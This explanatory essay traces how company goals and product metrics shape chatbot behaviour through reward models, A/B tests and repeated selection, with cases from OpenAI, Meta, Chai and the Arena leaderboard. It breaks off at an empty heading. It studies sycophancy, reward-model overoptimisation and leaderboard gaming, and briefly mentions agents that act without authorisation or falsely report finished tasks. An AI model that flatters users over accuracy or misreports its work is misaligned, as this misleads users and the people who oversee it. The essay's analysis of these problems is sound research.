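# How training and product objectives shape the behaviour of frontier AI models

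## From company goals to model behaviour

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets up a training process that favours some answers over others, rather than specifying how the model should answer each question. It trains several versions and picks one to release. Training and selection both require a way to tell better from worse, which the company has to choose. That choice affects, among other things, how long the answers are, how readily the model agrees with people, and whether it ends every reply with a question.

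### Four layers

Several decisions connect a company's goal to a chatbot's replies, and they can be described in four layers. The first is the company's goal, which may be growth, revenue, a mission, or some mixture. The second is a product metric, a number computed from users' behaviour that managers watch to see whether they are getting closer to the goal. Engineers use the metric to derive the third layer, which is either a training signal (the score or data that changes the model's weights) or a release test (a comparison used to choose which trained version to release). The fourth is the model's behaviour. Here, an objective is whatever a company tries to increase or a training process optimises, whether or not anyone has written it down.

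OpenAI shows how the top two layers can shift. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity, and for years its researchers cared mainly about producing impressive demonstrations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how that changed. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used the product. By October 2025 a staff memo listed a 5% increase in daily active users among its goals for the end of the year. According to US media reports cited in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the company also aimed for a billion users by early 2026 but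 missed that target. It had passed a billion by August.

In December 2026 the metric changed again. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported a memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put "time-discounted revenue" first. This is expected future revenue converted to its value today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, $100 due in a year counts as about $91. According to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed Bloomberg's reporting, Brockman told staff to aim at revenue itself rather than proxy metrics such as weekly active users, which measure it only indirectly. The gap between users and revenue is large, since only 100 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users pay.

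A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something people want but cannot measure directly. Brockman used the word for user numbers, but revenue is also a proxy if the goal is to benefit humanity. Brockman did tell staff to resist business pressures that interfere with the mission. A memo like this is evidence about only the top two layers. It does not show that anyone changed a reward in training, and a claim that a company goal produced a behaviour needs evidence for the steps in between.

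### How training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) describes a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and internet gambling. A model that had gone through the later stages answered in two sentences.

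Developers call those later stages post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. For some tasks, an ordinary program can rate the responses by testing the model's code or comparing its answer with a known solution. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

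Most conversation has no answer key, and there the usual judge is a reward model: a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of responses, records which they choose, and trains the reward model to give the chosen response the higher score. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, use the standard formula:

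probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that people should be equally likely to prefer either answer. If A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The score reflects what people in the comparison tended to pick, so if they picked confident answers over correct ones, confident answers will score higher.

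In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. Product objectives mostly enter through post-training, partly because it takes much less compute than pretraining. Lambert reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning on its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Reinforcement learning's share of compute has been growing across the industry since, but changing a chatbot's manner in post-training is still much quicker than repeating pretraining. Lambert says product questions at the labs quickly become questions about post-training.

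### Measuring use and comparing versions

Daily active users is the number of different people who use a product on a given day. Retention is the share who come back. If 1,000 people try a chatbot one Monday and 300 of them use it the next Monday, its one-week retention is 30%. A company cannot tell from either number alone whether a new model caused a change, because usage might have risen for another reason, such as the start of a school term.

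Companies get round this with an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must be caused by the version they used. At Meta, Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and measured the results over a week. They report the "lift", the percentage by which the new model's average exceeds the current one's. If 40% of people with the current model used the product on an average day and 41% of those with the new model did, the lift is 2.5%. A week is long enough to show whether people return within a few days, but too short to show how a year of use affects them.

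### Why nobody trains on daily active users directly

Daily active users would be a poor reward for reinforcement learning, even for a company whose goal is to increase them. Reinforcement learning requires a quick score for each of many thousands of responses, but daily active users is one number per day for the whole product. It also changes with holidays, advertising, outages and competitors' launches, and it doesn't show which conversations brought users back.

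Nie and colleagues explain the difficulty by pointing out that engagement metrics are non-differentiable, meaning that no formula gives the change in the metric for a small change in the model's weights. This can't be the whole obstacle, because reinforcement learning routinely uses pass-or-fail results from software tests, which aren't differentiable either. The lack of a score for each response is a bigger obstacle.

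One possible fix is to track individual users and give a reward of 1 if a person returns within some period and 0 otherwise. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe this as the ideal reward for the system that recommends pictures on Pinterest, the image-sharing site. They explain that they can't use it because returns are sparse and come late, and any one recommendation deserves only part of the credit. The same problem applies to chatbots, since a person who comes back on Tuesday may have read thirty replies on Monday.

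So the metric has to act by another route, and there are two.

One approach is to use a proxy, something engineers can observe immediately and that tends to accompany the outcome they want. Pinterest's team looked for behaviours within a single visit that predicted whether an occasional user would become a regular one, as about 4% did. Their screening model was useful but far from perfect. Given one user who would become a regular and one who would not, it ranked the two correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The proxy had to be chosen carefully, because clicks on pictures looked like a good sign under one way of adjusting the data but a bad sign once the team accounted for how many pictures each person had seen. Saving pictures and exploring related ones in depth were good signs under both adjustments. The team acknowledges that these correlations were observational,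 but A/B tests of the resulting rewards showed gains in engagement and retention.

Meta's equivalents for chat included one model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a response, and another that predicted whether the user would give the response a thumbs-up. Such models can score responses that no user has seen. Nie and colleagues used both predictions to select responses for fine-tuning, but a reward model built on comparisons made by trained annotators remained the main guide.

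The other route is the company's choice of which trained version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI made this choice in spring 2025. Engineers made many versions of an update, evaluations of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful, and A/B tests compared the remaining versions on real users. The metric used at this stage does not change any weights. A model may be released because people came back to it more often, even if no reward in its training referred to coming back.

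### Engagement, approval and usefulness

A company might measure engagement, approval or usefulness, which are easy to confuse. Engagement is how often, how long and how much people use a product. Nie and colleagues divide it into breadth, the average share of days (or other periods) on which a person uses the product, and depth, the average amount of use among those who use it. Approval is what users say they like, by pressing thumbs up or down or choosing between two responses. Usefulness is how much the product helps people do what they set out to do, judged by the result.

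A student with a history essay due in the morning might paste a draft into a chatbot and ask for help. This kind of use is common. About one ChatGPT message in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of a study of ChatGPT use.

If a student only wants a finished essay, the most useful reply fixes the whole draft at once. The student gives it a thumbs up and leaves after five minutes, so the reply scores high on approval and usefulness but produces almost no engagement. A chatbot that offered a catchier title, then a longer conclusion, then a quiz on the essay's topic would score better on time spent but waste the student's time.

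Now suppose the student makes the same request, word for word, but wants to learn to write. The finished essay still gets a thumbs up, and it may also improve retention, because a student who has learned nothing will need the chatbot again next week. The useful reply would have pointed to the paragraph where the argument breaks down and asked for another attempt, which is tiresome at eleven at night and may well get a thumbs down. Its benefit appears a month later in an exam, which product metrics don't measure.

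In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI puts "having done what you came for" above time spent or clicks, and adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things that are useful. They often do, but a student who keeps returning because they haven't learned anything counts the same as one who returns because each visit taught them something. Retention therefore has to be combined with another measure before it can indicate usefulness.

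### Sycophancy and the weight on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Warmth alone doesn't qualify, and neither does praise for good work. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) judges sycophancy by whether the model will push back, hold its position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly whatever the person wants to hear. By that test, 9% of the conversations Anthropic examined contained sycophancy.

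A reward can favour a behaviour without anyone intending it to. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes deciding what to reward, and how much, as one of the central difficulties of reinforcement learning. Developers commonly combine several criteria into one number. OpenAI, for example, weighs correctness and safety alongside whether users like the answer.

Say the student's essay argues that Napoleon's seizure of power caused the French Revolution. An accurate response points out that Napoleon took power ten years after the Revolution began, so the argument needs rebuilding. A flattering response admires the bold thesis and corrects the commas. Give the accurate response 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one 0.6 for accuracy (the commas are right) and 0.7 for approval. These numbers are invented. If *w* is the weight on approval, then

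total reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Accurate response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The preference flips at *w* = 0.6. Below that weight, training makes the correction more likely relative to the flattery; above it, the reverse. The push is weak near the crossing, where the scores barely differ, and grows with distance from it. In general the flip comes at

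*w* = accuracy lead / (accuracy lead + approval lead)

where the accuracy lead is the accurate response's advantage on accuracy (0.3 here) and the approval lead is the flattering response's advantage on approval (0.2).

No single weight on approval is safe. If this student enjoys praise more than most and the approval lead doubles to 0.4, the flip point drops to about 0.43, so a weight of 0.5 now favours the compliment instead of the correction. The quality of the accuracy check matters just as much. With the approval lead at its original level, a checker that only partly catches the Napoleon problem and measures an accuracy lead of 0.05 lowers the flip point to 0.2. If the checker finds no difference in accuracy on a question, any weight on approval above zero favours the more pleasing answer.

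Questions whose answers are hard to check are common in conversations about faith or a failing relationship. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, compared with 9% overall. We would expect this if approval has more influence on a model's answers when accuracy is hard to check. But people may also press harder for agreement on these subjects, and the percentages alone can't separate the two explanations.

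## How repeated selection climbs a metric

The weight on approval in the Napoleon example acts within a single training run. Companies also repeatedly choose which of several trained versions to release. If a company always releases the version that scores best on some metric and builds the next batch from it, the score tends to rise, and so does anything that tends to accompany a high score. Engineers call this repeated selection hill climbing.

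### Two loops

Hill climbing gets its name from picturing every possible version of a model as a point on a map, with its score as the height of the ground there. A climber in fog can't see the summit but can test the ground nearby and step to the highest spot. Nie and colleagues planned the development of Meta's chat characters this way, with engagement as the height. They sampled conversations around the current model, trained reward models to estimate engagement between the samples, and updated the model in the direction that raised the estimate. Each update had to be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting, which here means raising estimated engagement without raising actual engagement.

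Their process had two nested loops. In the inner loop, a training run used the reward models to adjust the model's weights many times. In the outer loop, the team compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), chose one to deploy and gathered fresh conversations from its users. They repeated the outer loop for 15 versions.

A tool for finding bugs in code went through the same two loops. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried to raise a score combining precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) with recall (the share of real bugs that the tool reports). The score for a whole set of tasks isn't the average of the scores on each task, so the team used a linear approximation that can be averaged across tasks as the reward in the inner loop. In the outer loop, coworkers tried each trained version in their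 own work and reported problems. Early versions flagged so many harmless changes as bugs that the team redefined the target score to emphasise precision more, changed the reward to match, and retrained the tool.

A metric that appears in no reward can still decide which version of a model a company releases, and its influence grows when the selection is repeated. Suppose a company trains ten candidates purely for accuracy. They will still differ in manner, because the engineers vary the data and settings and because training involves chance. The company releases the candidate with the highest one-week retention and builds ten more from it. After several rounds, traits that raise retention can accumulate even though no candidate was trained for them, just as breeders made greyhounds fast by choosing which dogs to breed.

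Developers routinely choose between finished versions of a model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), they typically end up with several candidates that excel at different tasks but perform about equally well overall, and a clear lead on a public leaderboard can tip the decision. OpenAI also chose between finished versions in spring 2025, when it selected a GPT-4o candidate known as HH.

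### How much one choice achieves

If the candidates' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's average lead, measured in standard deviations, depends only on the number of candidates. About two thirds of candidates score within one standard deviation of the average.

| Candidates | Winner's average lead (standard deviations) | Most information in the choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
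| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |

Returns diminish quickly. Generating a hundred candidates takes ten times as much work as generating ten, but adds less than one standard deviation to the lead. The lead can never exceed √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, where *n* is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm, and it gets proportionally closer to that limit as *n* grows.

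Repeated selection raises the score much more than a bigger batch does. Testing fifty candidates at once yields a lead of 2.25. If the company instead tests them in five rounds of ten and builds each batch from the previous winner, each round adds 1.54, for a total of 7.7. This assumes that each batch inherits the winner's full score and varies as much as the first.

The last column of the table gives a different kind of limit. Picking one option out of *n* conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among ten candidates therefore carries at most 3.3 bits about what users prefer, and five such choices carry at most 16.6, whereas a training set of 300,000 comparisons between pairs of responses can carry up to 300,000. Selection between finished models can favour a broad difference that already exists among the candidates, such as warmth or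 length, but five rounds of it couldn't produce an elaborate new skill. The limit covers only the choice itself. Engineers who also study how much each candidate won by, and with which users, learn more and can use it to design the next batch.

The two columns are formally linked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that when the true values of the options follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no selection rule can gain more than σ√(2*K*) on average. Here *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of choices departs from the old one. Taking the best of *n* random options produces a divergence of at most ln *n*, which is the same quantity as log₂ *n* in different units. For ten options, the bound is 2.15 standard deviations, while taking the best gains 1.54 on average.

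### What moves along with the metric

Now take a trait that nobody is selecting for, such as how often the model compliments the user. Let *r* be the correlation between this trait and the metric across the candidates. If both follow bell curves, a candidate that is one standard deviation above average on the metric is, on average, *r* standard deviations above average on the trait. So

average change in the trait per round = *r* × winner's lead on the metric × *s*

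where *s* is the trait's standard deviation across candidates. With a correlation of 0.3 and ten candidates, the trait moves 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations a round. Over five rounds, with equal fresh variation each time, it moves about 2.3.

Animal breeders call this a correlated response. The geneticist George Price published a more general version in 1970. In his equation, selection changes a population's average trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. When a company releases one candidate out of *n*, that candidate has a success of 1 and the rest have 0, so this reduces to the winner's trait minus the batch's average. A second term accounts for differences between parents and offspring, such as when a winner's successors are less complimentary than the winner was.

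A shift of 2.3 standard deviations may be large or trivial, depending on how much the candidates differ. If the share of replies containing a compliment has a standard deviation of one percentage point across candidates, five rounds of selection raise it by 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of ten points, the same five rounds raise it by 23 points, which users would notice.

The figure is also an average over many hypothetical histories, while a company has only one. Under the same assumptions, the five-round total has a standard deviation of about 2.2. In roughly one history in seven, the trait would end lower than it began despite its positive correlation with the metric. A trait unrelated to the metric would rise by 2.3 or more in about 15% of histories, purely because the winning candidates happened to have more of it. A chatbot becoming more flattering over five releases is therefore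 weak evidence that a metric caused the change. Comparing many candidates within each round to see whether the flattering ones score higher would give much better evidence, but companies rarely publish such comparisons.

Several things can make the drift smaller than this sum predicts. Candidates from the same training run may be nearly identical, which leaves little to choose between. The company may build the next batch from an older model, so that only part of the winner's lead carries over; if half does, the five-round total drops from 2.3 to about 1.15. The correlation can also change as the trait increases. A few compliments may bring people back while a constant stream annoys them, and the drift then stops by itself once the correlation falls to zero. Or the company may reject any candidate that flatters more than a set limit, which stops the drift at that limit, but only if the company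 measures flattery.

### Where the climb goes wrong

Repeated selection can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a larger change could raise it. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded their bug-finding model for accuracy and speed together from the start. The model tended to become very fast but shallow, meeting the time target but missing real bugs. Thinking for longer would have lost it the speed bonus before making it more accurate. They got a stronger model by training for accuracy first and adding the penalty for slowness afterwards.

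Selection also favours lucky candidates. A measured score is partly the candidate's real quality and partly noise, for example from which users happened to land in its test group. If the two vary equally, the winner of ten will on average appear to be 2.18 standard deviations of real quality above the mean but will actually be only 1.09 above it. Half of its apparent advantage is luck, even though every measurement was unbiased. The unselected trait also moves less, by 0.33 a round instead of 0.46, because part of the selection acts on noise.

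This is the winner's curse, which economists know from oil lease auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies it to rankings of language models and finds that the bias remains even if the set of models is fixed, nobody has trained on the test and each model takes it once. Sorting by score is enough to put lucky models near the top. The paper proposes a resampling method that estimates the bias at each position in a ranking. A company can also test the winner again on new users and rely only on the second result.

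The users a company tests on, and their preferences, can also change between rounds of selection. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like a chatty model and 400 prefer a terse one. The chatty version wins, and half of the users who preferred the terse one leave. In the next round, 600 of the remaining 800 users like chattiness, so support has risen from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen to any product that is tested on its current users. Users who stay can change too, for example by tiring of a joke they enjoyed in the first week. Even if each version beats the one before it, the last may therefore be one that would lose to the first, because each comparison was judged by different users or by users whose tastes had changed.

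### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them to control something. Many targets remain informative under mild pressure, so the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which the relation between a measure and the goal it stands for can fail.

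Regressional Goodhart is a broader form of the winner's curse. The company's real goal is one of the traits correlated with the metric. If the correlation is 0.8, a lead of 1.54 standard deviations on the metric brings an average gain of only 1.23 on the goal. The goal still improves, and harder selection won't make it worse as long as the relation between metric and goal stays a straight upward line.

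Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a model into situations where the usual relation between the metric and the goal no longer holds. A reward model trained on ordinary conversations may give high scores to strange ones that its training data didn't cover. Meta's version 12, which scored unusually well with a reward model and then did worse than expected in its A/B test, fits this description.

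In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal rise together without the metric causing the goal. For instance, satisfied users might send more messages. A company that makes its chatbot end every reply with a question will get more messages, but it hasn't made anyone more satisfied.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people who want the rewards attached to a metric find ways to raise it that its designers didn't intend. Public leaderboards are prone to this because developers compete on a measure that someone else maintains.

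### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers can measure the damage directly if they know the true goal, but they never fully know human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model's responses against the proxies with increasing strength, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell as the responses moved further from the original model's. Overoptimisation is this last stage, in which a higher proxy score comes with a lower gold score.

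For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

gain = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence *K* between the optimised model and the original. The constant α sets how useful the proxy is at the start, and β sets how fast it becomes misleading. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. A little calculus puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, invented values, the gain peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and is back to zero when *d* reaches 7.4. A developer who watched only the proxy would see no warning at either point.

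The language models of 2022 were weak by current standards, but later experiments have produced curves of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, which some had hoped would avoid the problem by removing the separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The 2022 formula fitted the results well, although another simple curve in *d* fitted about equally well. Correcting for the length of responses didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

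Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one with a model in which the best achievable gain is proportional to the square root of the smaller of *K* and ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Optimising harder helps until *K* is about as large as ln *M*. Beyond that point the data can't support further gains, and a developer who continues risks overoptimisation.

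They tested the part about data with a large gold model and three sizes of proxy, training on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated up to 8,192 responses per question, selected the one the proxy scored highest, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of responses. For the smallest proxy, the square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close for the data to show which of the two curves was right. For the larger proxies, the square-root curve fit better. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

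On either curve, protection grows slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln *M*, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The judge in these experiments is still a model, so they show how a proxy departs from a known target but leave open how far the same numbers hold for people.

### A leaderboard as the metric

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. The scale follows chess's Elo ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason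 to try to raise their models' scores.

Singh and colleagues examined two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants in private and published only the score of their favourite. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. They also counted 10 from Google and found none from academic labs.

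*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates how much picking the best of several variants could raise a score, but its figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The gain depends heavily on that spread. In the table above, the best of 10 leads by 1.54 standard deviations and the best of 20 by 1.87, so the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second implies about 27.

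LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 privately tested models, with 3,000 votes each, raises the score by about 11 points, and that this boost disappears as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the boost comes only from luck. With 3,000 evenly divided votes, the random error in a score is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. But Singh and colleagues also counted real differences between the variants, which new votes don't remove. LMArena considers those gains legitimate, because it sees helping developers find their best model as part of a good benchmark's purpose. A competitor with only one attempt might reasonably object that the ranking then partly measures the number of attempts.

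Cohere's researchers also ran the experiment on LMArena's live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. As LMArena pointed out, the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. The researchers' point was that someone who may discard the lower score can benefit from that noise. The ranges for the two different versions also overlap slightly, so that pair doesn't establish a real difference in quality.

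Other parts of the dispute are about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and gave 40.9%. The paper counted fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from those whose developers release only the weights (29.7%), and the sum is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also denied that its testing policy was unstated. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard at the time, had published rules for testing unreleased models. In a later version, the *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena added an explicit statement that every developer may test several variants, as it had promised in its reply.

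The leaderboard can also feed the inner loop, because developers receive data from the contests their models take part in. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena countered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't measure votes by people. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that a developer can train towards a leaderboard's style without a matching improvement elsewhere.

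### Llama 4

In its Llama 4 announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model scored 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable model was a different version, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

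LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. When LMArena added the unmodified version, it ranked below months-old rivals, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

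Meta had a partial defence. It had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated the results. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving as the company's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts.

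It is unclear how much of the experimental model's style came from training on preferences and how much from picking among the 27 variants. The episode is good evidence of what the board's voters rewarded, but weaker evidence of how selection changes the models people use, because Meta showed the public the voters' favourite and released a different version.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer who wants a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the board if they differ. Scores from anonymous testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers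 choose the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) used to test a public model, but the October version no longer includes that permission.

Arena still allows private selection. Developers can test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score settles. Singh and colleagues had urged the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. New votes can correct the winning variant's score if luck inflated it, but they don't change the variant's style.

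Measuring preferences has become a business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, earned by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such an analysis can show a customer which kinds of request a candidate model loses on, which is far more information than the 3.3 bits in a choice among ten candidates.

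Arena has also begun to rank models on things other than votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the June 2026 launch of a board for AI agents, which uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to repeat a request. An index added in October tracks whether agents take unauthorised actions or falsely report that they have finished a task. These measures are closer to usefulness than a vote between two replies, but they are still proxies. One of them, a steerability score, originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, while one that got everything right the first time received no credit. Arena changed the formula in September to count every response it could judge.

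## Training chatbots for engagement

Chai Research and Meta have both published accounts of deliberately making social chatbots more engaging. People use these chatbots for company and entertainment rather than to complete tasks. These two projects are the clearest cases of a product metric shaping a model, because both companies named engagement as the target and ran randomised tests to check whether they had raised it.

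### Chai's pseudo-labels

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tried to get more users to come back. The team started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. To identify engaging replies, they used pseudo-labels, which are labels inferred from what users did, because paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive.

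One pseudo-label counted a reply as good if the user went on to send at least one or two more messages. Another counted it as good unless the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A third used star ratings. The team trained small reward models on these labels and left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot produced four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

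In a thirty-day test, separate groups of new users got either no reward model or one of three:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, and the company didn't publish the underlying rates.

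All three reward models lengthened conversations and brought more users back, as Irvine and colleagues had assumed captivating replies would, but the one that lengthened conversations most raised the number of returning users least. The gap between increases of 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its combined uncertainty, so it is probably real, though a repeat would help confirm it. One explanation is that people come back to an app that doesn't annoy them, whereas a reply can prolong a conversation without making them want another. The star ratings fit this, since avoiding bad replies mattered more than chasing perfect ones. Rewarding replies likely to get at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but rewarding only those likely to get all four barely helped.

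The paper is unfinished (one result still reads "X%"), and the company was testing its own product. But because the company assigned users at random, the test is good evidence that rewards based on users' behaviour can raise retention. It doesn't show whether the extra conversations benefited those users.

### Meta's cycle

Meta added reinforcement learning and worked on a much larger scale. For each of their 15 versions, Nie and colleagues sampled conversations from recent traffic, filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped any one character at 3% of the sample. Annotators read these conversations or chatted with the characters themselves, and picked the more engaging of two replies. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The team trained its main reward model, the "preference model", on these comparisons. It also trained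 "user-signal models" to predict continued conversations, thumbs up, heart reactions and written feedback.

The team next used rejection sampling. A model wrote several replies to a message, a reward model scored them, and the best one joined the training set if its score passed a threshold. Meta was training its model to write such replies, whereas Chai had picked the best reply while the user waited. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open models, on these and other examples, patched urgent safety and style problems, and then ran reinforcement learning against the preference model's scores. The reward covered one reply at a time, so it did not directly favour planning to keep someone talking over many turns.

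Fresh training data made a large difference to engagement. The team trained two models from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on older conversations. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

### What the tests found

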